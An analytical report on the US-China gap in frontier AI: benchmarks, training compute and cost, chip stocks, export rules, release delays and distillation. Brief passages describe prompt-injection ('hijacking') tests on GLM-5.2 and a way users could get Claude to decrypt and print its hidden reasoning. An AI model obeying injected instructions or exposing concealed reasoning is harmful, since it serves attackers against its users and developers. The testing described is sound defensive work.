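METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes.

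METR has no current figure for a leading Chinese model. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Its update log, which runs to 8 May 2026, lists about ten models from American companies after that, but no Chinese ones. METR has also moved to a larger set of tasks since it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The data for the new set contain no Chinese models, according to the forum post *louismegatron's Shortform*.

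Their absence is not evidence that they would do badly. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation and doesn't try to cover every important release. Open-weight models take extra work because METR has to find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks. Even a new measurement might be of limited use, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Mythos Preview is already near that limit.

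The forum post uses the older data to argue that Chinese models could match American ones by trying each task twice, and would still be cheaper. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Attempts at the same task are not independent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 per cent to only 58, compared with 75 if attempts were independent. Somebody also has to work out which of the two attempts was right. If Chinese models behave in the same way, repeated attempts will close much less of the gap than the formula for independent attempts suggests.

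UK AISI's cyber range is a partial substitute for a time horizon, since a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. But it tests only one kind of work, and Chinese models have done much better on some other long tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 second on AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office assignments. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional tasks, K3 scored 1,668, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 and behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,760. K3 came first, with 53 per cent, on a test of automating routine work across business software.

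### Where Kimi K3 led

Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But in web development, users voted K3 the best in the world.

Code Arena: Frontend asks people to choose between web pages built by different models, without telling them which model built each page. K3 scored 1,679, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,618, according to The Decoder. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. Under the usual Elo formula, a 48-point lead means that people should prefer K3's page to Claude Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

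Chinese models had been close for some months. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, an article from the spring, gives the scores for late April 2026 in what appears to be the same ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 1,565, while Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 1,534 and Moonshot's K2.6 had 1,529. With a 31-point gap, voters would have preferred GLM-5.1's page to Claude's about 46 per cent of the time.

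People who vote on web pages reward appearance, and in a short trial they may not notice an attractive page's faults. This objection applies less to K3's other strong result, on KernelBench, where Scaling01 puts it level with Claude Fable 5. KernelBench tests the writing of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. Faster kernels get more work out of the same chips, so this skill directly helps a company short of advanced hardware. It also speeds up AI research. A government worried about how quickly China can improve its models might reasonably give this skill more weight than web design.

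### New, long or little-practised tasks

This pattern might arise because Chinese models do worse on tasks they have not seen, on long tasks, or on kinds of work that their developers have not trained them for. The next table sorts K3's results by these three factors. The column on Moonshot's own results uses the 35 benchmarks that the company published at launch as a rough sign of where it put its effort.

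| Test | Tasks public? | Long tasks? | Field covered in Moonshot's own results? | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | No fixed set | No | Yes | First |
| AA-Briefcase | No | Yes | Yes | Second |
| ExploitBench | Yes | Yes | No | 32%, against 76% |
| The Last Ones | No | Yes | No | Step 17, against 28.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Almost none | Yes | Barely | 39%, against about 90% |

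K3 did well in fields where Moonshot had published its own results and badly in those it had left out or barely covered. Moonshot published 12 results for agentic work and eight for coding, but none for hacking. Scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among Moonshot's results, only general tests that include some mathematics. This coverage fits K3's results better than whether a test's tasks are private or long, neither of which explains them alone. K3 did well on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private and long, and badly on ExploitBench, whose tasks are public.

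That is suggestive, but a company may also leave a field out of its announcement because it knows the results are poor. In that case, the omission wouldn't be evidence of how much the developer had trained the model for that field. Moonshot hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Five tests of one model are also a small sample.

UK AISI's study gives better evidence on the effect of task length because it compares short and long tasks within one field. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each at least two months further behind on the long tasks in the cyber range than on the short tasks. Long hacking tasks therefore probably do cause extra trouble for Chinese models. K3's results on office work suggest that training can remove much of that trouble, since developers can train models on long assignments as well as short ones.

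CAISI's hijacking tests give limited evidence about the effect of novelty. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to trick an AI agent into working for them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When it used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. Training a model against known attacks would produce this result. But attacks designed for a particular model are also harder to resist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

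Test difficulty is a fourth possible explanation, and it overlaps with the others. The same gap in ability can look tiny on an easy test and large on a harder one, which probably explains much of the contrast between school mathematics and FrontierMath. It can't explain why K3 beat every American model at making web pages.

A national average also hides differences between Chinese developers. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on long professional assignments in fields such as tax and healthcare. In one of its rankings from late 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.3, close to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 22. Kimi K3 scored 13.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9. Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in tests that expose weaknesses. GLM-5.3 is also a newer model than K3. Still, K3 came second in the world on a different set of long office tasks, despite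 scoring well below two other Chinese models on *DAYJOB*. Differences in what each company trained its model to do could explain that result, whereas a weakness shared by all Chinese models would not.

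## Training compute and what DeepSeek-V3 and R1 showed

A model's capabilities depend on how much computation its developer had available and what the developer trained it for. The gap in computation between the two countries is much larger than the gap in test scores. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much training compute as most leading Chinese models of 2025, which were only months behind the US frontier. This mismatch first attracted wide attention in January 2025, after the releases of DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

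### Calculating compute from parameters and data

During training, a model processes its data one token at a time. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

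DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. So the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

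Using all 671 billion parameters would make the answer 18 times too high.

We can check the estimate against the time the chips ran. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. That is 9.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds. At a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so they ran at about 34 per cent of their peak, which is believable for a large training run. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so it could have reached that rate without extraordinary engineering.

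The check shows that the reported run was possible, but not that the report is accurate. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and chip-hours the training used. If the true number of chip-hours were twice the reported figure, the chips would have run at 17 per cent of their peak, which is poor but possible.

### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

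| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final run. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, data and the full price of buying the chips. The 2,048 H800s in the cluster DeepSeek used would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The total also leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

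A fairer comparison is therefore with the cost of another single training run, not with an American company's annual budget. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At V3's efficiency and rental price, a run of that size would cost about $36 million. By this comparison, V3 was six times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times.

### What R1 added

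R1 started from V3's base model and added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes an experimental version that DeepSeek made first, called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it on problems that a program could mark, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code. This training used no worked solutions written by people.

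The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If answer *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes text like the right answers more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

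R1-Zero reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the longer process that produced R1:

1. DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It selected good answers from the resulting model, added material on other subjects, and trained on about 800,000 examples in all.
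4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, when the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. The cost was $294,000, or 147,000 H800 hours, again at $2 an hour. This is about 5 per cent of V3's total. Because R1 was built on V3, the two costs should be counted together. They add up to about $5.9 million, with the same omissions as V3's figure.

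### Why opinions changed in January 2025

OpenAI had introduced reasoning models only in September 2024 and had not published its method. R1 was roughly one to four months behind, depending on how one counts, and DeepSeek released the weights and explained how it had trained the model. Many people had expected chip export restrictions to keep China further behind. The reported cost suggested that a Chinese company could get near the frontier without the computing power that American companies were buying.

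Some commentators concluded that the restrictions had failed. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from the summer of 2025, cited DeepSeek's success and then Z.ai's GLM-4.5 as evidence. It noted that GLM-4.5 ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips, about half as much hardware as DeepSeek's model needed. But that is the hardware needed to run one copy of the model, not to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.5 took 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than V3 or R1 took.

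V3 is also a weak test of the later restrictions because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 US limits, and BIS didn't restrict its export to China until October 2023.

RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but argued that America's main advantage was its much larger total stock of chips. The prediction was wrong by Epoch AI's index, on which American models stayed ahead throughout 2025. The argument about chips has held up better.

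### Estimates for other models

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The table gives some of these estimates, with ECI scores from the edition that ends in December 2025.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 139.3 |
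| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Likely | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3 reasoning model | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open weights) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Confident | 139.6 |
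| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 145.1 |

Compute estimates for Chinese models are generally more reliable because developers of open-weight models tend to publish the number of active parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI lists the training compute of most models near the US frontier in 2025 as unknown, including o3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4 models.

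Training compute is a poor predictor of which of two models is better. Training Grok 4 probably took several times as much compute as training GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Among Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking used only slightly more training compute than R1 but scored nearly six points higher. Most leading Chinese models of 2025 were trained with between 3 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so better data and methods must account for most of that year's improvement. Those methods may have included distillation from American models.

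Estimates for Chinese models of 2026 are scarcer and rougher. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters, which observers took to be V4.1-Pro. Chinese media estimated that such a model would need 50 to 60 trillion tokens. The article doesn't give the number of active parameters, but if their share were between those of V4.1-Flash (3 per cent) and V3 (5.5 per cent), training would take roughly 1.7 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would be five to 12 times V3's compute and about as much as GPT-4's, but far below Grok 4's.

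### Was V3 unusually efficient?

GPT-4 used about 6.4 times as much compute as V3, but it came out 21 months earlier. Developers are always finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.9 a year, a model released 21 months after GPT-4 could match it with V3's budget, because

2.9<sup>21/12</sup> ≈ 6.4

V3 outperformed GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which score four to eight points above GPT-4 on the ECI. So DeepSeek's efficiency gain must have been larger than 2.9 a year.

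American developers were making similar progress. In July 2024, five months before V3, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that scored 127.0, slightly above the original GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4 by 16 points with perhaps 1.6 times the compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as R1 with only slightly more compute, though it came out seven months later and OpenAI could learn from its own stronger models.

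Other comparisons suggest that DeepSeek used compute unusually efficiently. Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored only two points more than V3's March update. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out six months before V3 and used about eight times as much compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. Ordinary efficiency progress, at a factor of 2.9 a year, would explain a factor of only 1.7 over those six months.

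DeepSeek was probably among the most efficient developers in the world, and well ahead of xAI. But much of V3's advantage over GPT-4 came from progress across the whole industry. V3 didn't show that compute had stopped mattering, since American companies could apply the same methods, many of which DeepSeek published, to far more chips.

### The countries' total stocks

The compute used to train one model is only a small part of what a country has. A country's total compute limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how much work those models do.

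Analysts measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The method ignores differences in memory, connections and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The exact share depends on what one counts:

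- **Ownership.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned about 70 per cent. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips.
- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The range is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
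- **Rented chips.** A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uses compute that neither of the Chinese shares above includes. The compute available to Chinese developers was therefore larger than the amount in China.

The smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training.

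V3's cluster was about a thousandth of China's stock of chips, so a national shortage couldn't have prevented a run of that size. A shortage could still constrain larger runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips ran as efficiently as V3's did, the site could repeat V3's pretraining in about a day and a half, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is about 14 times as large, could do the larger run in about two weeks.

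China will find it hard to catch up by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, Nvidia would by 2028 have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together account for the roughly hundredfold gap. Money is also a constraint, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

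US policy could change these figures. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for certain chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so such exports would more than double China's stock.

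### The new rule on rented chips

Renting chips became attractive because the law seemed to allow it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as the US tightened restrictions on China. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already banned renting such chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate this. The November 2026 rule may therefore be open to challenge in court.

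The rule's threshold, equivalent to about 750 H100s, would still allow a company to train a model like V3. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take a little over four months to pretrain V3, and roughly two to four years to train the 2-trillion-parameter model described above. So a company that obeys the rule can rent enough computing power for experiments and smaller models, but not for a new flagship. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, which closes one way round the limit.

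Moonshot appears to be the most exposed, because it relies on chips it rents overseas. A source quoted in The Business Times said capacity in China couldn't replace what Moonshot would lose, and that the time between its major releases could double to a year or more. Moonshot has looked for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

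The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence that the rule is working. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the rule had been in effect for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, so the rule can't explain most of it. The accounts of both companies' problems also come from anonymous sources.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek has chosen to depend less on Nvidia. In its first attempt, it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and postponed the model in 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest.

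In June 2026, a team led by Huawei claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). In September, Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) described joint work by DeepSeek and Huawei on software for a group of 128 Ascend 950 chips. Both are useful steps, but much smaller than pretraining a frontier model.

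DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. It has so far used them mainly to run its models, according to Chinese industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware. The Standard reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on domestic chips is one of the company's biggest bets and must succeed.

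Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 950DT at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> for Nvidia's Rubin, and with about a fifth of Rubin's memory bandwidth. DeepSeek could make up for slower chips by using more of them, but Huawei's limited output makes that difficult. Huawei's software is also less mature. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls it bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

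### Does a compute gap have to become a capability gap?

The simplest argument that having more chips still matters is that efficient methods help every developer. If a new technique lets DeepSeek do with one chip what used to take three, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too. Richer developers can also run more experiments, so they should find more such techniques. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that the number of chips used in training is growing fast. GPT-4 took about 25,000, and the largest runs could take millions by 2030.

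The opposing argument is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a fixed amount on training compute with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper proves that the gap between their scores eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, because both approach that maximum. On a measure without a maximum, under mild conditions, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

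Two models' test scores can converge while their abilities diverge. Suppose, for example, that a test has the S-shaped score curve used in item response theory, and both models start two units of ability below the test's difficulty. The leader then gains two units a year and the follower gains one.

| Year | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
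| 0 | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 38 | 2 |
| 4 | 88% | 99.8% | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 98% | 99.995% | 2 | 6 |

By year 6, the follower has nearly caught up on this test, but it is further behind than ever on harder tasks that the test doesn't include.

Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same law, seven times as much compute, the ratio of the two countries' stocks, would cut errors by only about a quarter. But small differences in reliability build up over long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps finishes a 500-step task 0.7 per cent of the time. If its error rate falls by a quarter, it finishes 2.3 per cent of the time, more than three times as often.

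So far, the compute gap has produced a smaller capability gap than a simple calculation would predict. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, by Epoch AI's estimates. If Chinese developers had kept their compute constant and improved their efficiency by a factor of 2.9 a year, they would have needed about two and a half years to match GPT-5. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched it in eight months. This may be because Z.ai used more compute than Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, because distillation saved Chinese developers a lot of work, or because their efficiency improved by more than a factor of 2.9 a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative.

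Chinese developers kept the gap to eight months while many of them could rent Nvidia chips abroad. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by VOA, says the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

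## Unreleased models and distillation

A Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips would show what its developer can do without American hardware. But the developer might still have trained it on answers from American models, and a benchmark score doesn't show how much it depended on them. Benchmarks also miss models that companies have finished but not released. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones do, the gap between the models inside the two countries' labs is larger than the gap between those customers can use.

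### Correcting for release delays

Suppose an American company first has some capability on day *a* and releases it after a delay of *d*<sub>US</sub>. A Chinese company reaches the same capability on day *b* and releases it after a delay of *d*<sub>China</sub>. The gap between the laboratories is *b* − *a*, but outsiders see the gap between the releases:

(*b* + *d*<sub>China</sub>) − (*a* + *d*<sub>US</sub>)

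Rearranging gives the correction:

gap between laboratories = gap between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of an American company taking a long time to release a model. According to scaling01, the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, says employees could first use it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but only for selected organisations. It released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 105 days after employees could first use Mythos Preview.

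The 42 days are the better measure of delay, though scaling01 isn't certain that the February version was the one Anthropic later announced. Fable 5 is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training, so some of the 105 days went into making a different product.

Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the Chinese lab Z.ai takes days, not months, to release a finished model. This is an outsider's guess, and the delay depends on what counts as a release. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to subscribers of its coding service the day it announced the model, but planned to publish the weights two weeks later.

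The table applies the correction to Kimi K3, which was about 4.9 months behind on Epoch AI's index when it was released. The delays are assumptions, since Moonshot hasn't published its own.

| US delay | Chinese delay | Gap between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 4.9 months |
| 42 days | 5 days | 6.1 months |
| 105 days | 5 days | 8.2 months |
| 42 days | 90 days | 3.3 months |

The third row is probably too high for Kimi K3. The relevant US delay is the one for the older American models that K3 matched, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI's internal dates for those aren't known. Anthropic had more reason than usual to wait with Mythos Preview because of its exceptional hacking abilities. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing might add about a month to the gap, which seems a more reasonable allowance for an ordinary model.

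The delay in releasing Mythos Preview will affect the measured gap once a Chinese model reaches its level. scaling01's trend line for China puts that 12.4 months after Anthropic's staff began using the model, 11 months after its announcement, and 8.9 months after Fable 5 came out.

Lambert thinks these delays are probably the main reason Chinese companies stay close to the frontier. While an American company tests a finished model, a Chinese one can keep improving its own. Quick releases may also help Chinese companies if future models improve by learning from how customers use them.

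### Models that outsiders cannot use

American companies withheld some of their strongest capabilities from ordinary customers in 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations in its Project Glasswing programme. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" level of its risk framework. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. The post complains that every leading company now has a model that most people are not allowed to use.

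Some withheld models appear in comparisons, such as Mythos Preview in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2. But nobody outside a company can test a model that the company hasn't announced. When K3 came out in July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over hacking and weapons risks. Both models were out by early September, about seven weeks later. That timing fits the guess, but the companies could also have finished the models in August.

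Chinese companies have unreleased models too. By the autumn DeepSeek was training a much larger model than V4.1 Flash, and Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Adding the American delay without subtracting the Chinese one would therefore exaggerate the gap. Lambert is still almost certain that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are much stronger than those at Z.ai and Moonshot. Chinese start-ups that need good scores to raise money have a strong reason to release a better model quickly, although a shortage of chips for serving customers could make them wait. So the correction for release delay is probably positive, but could be anywhere from a few weeks to about three months.

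### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In **distillation**, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The practice is common and often legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute with China is about distillation without permission from the teacher's owner.

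A company distilling its own model can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "increase" 60 per cent and "rise" 35 per cent, the student can learn that both are good choices. A competitor using an online service usually sees only the word the teacher picked. It can still train the student to make the teacher's text more likely. For a request *x* and a reply made up of the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, training tries to increase

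∑ log *p*(*w<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *p* is the student's probability for each token, given the request and the tokens before it.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, lists three things a student can learn from: the teacher's answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better. The judgments can provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and a teacher can also generate practice tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, how capable the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its developer collects and how much computing power the developer has for training.

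Distillation doesn't give a competitor the teacher's weights, training methods or computing systems. The student also can't easily learn a skill that the teacher refuses to use. It still needs a good base model, which takes a lot of ordinary data and computation to build.

### Why companies hide their models' reasoning

A model's final answer may be a single corrected line of code, but its reasoning can include the possible causes it considered, the tests it ran and the mistakes it noticed, all of which can help a student model learn to solve similar problems. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes long reasoning traces as a weakness for companies that want to protect a frontier model, because the traces are valuable training data.

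OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the full reasoning of their models. Anthropic sends Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which their programs send back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit earlier parts of the conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Distillers can also ask a model to write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still be good training material.

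OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's exact reasoning, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). It trained two versions of the same student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw what a normal user sees, including the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and behind when it had less.

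OpenAI concludes that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results also suggest that a student can learn a lot from what remains visible. The study can't measure how much, because both students had learned from the teacher. That would require a third student with no access to the teacher's work.

### The allegations and the Chinese replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, an American technology and national security think tank, describes the June accusation.

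| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

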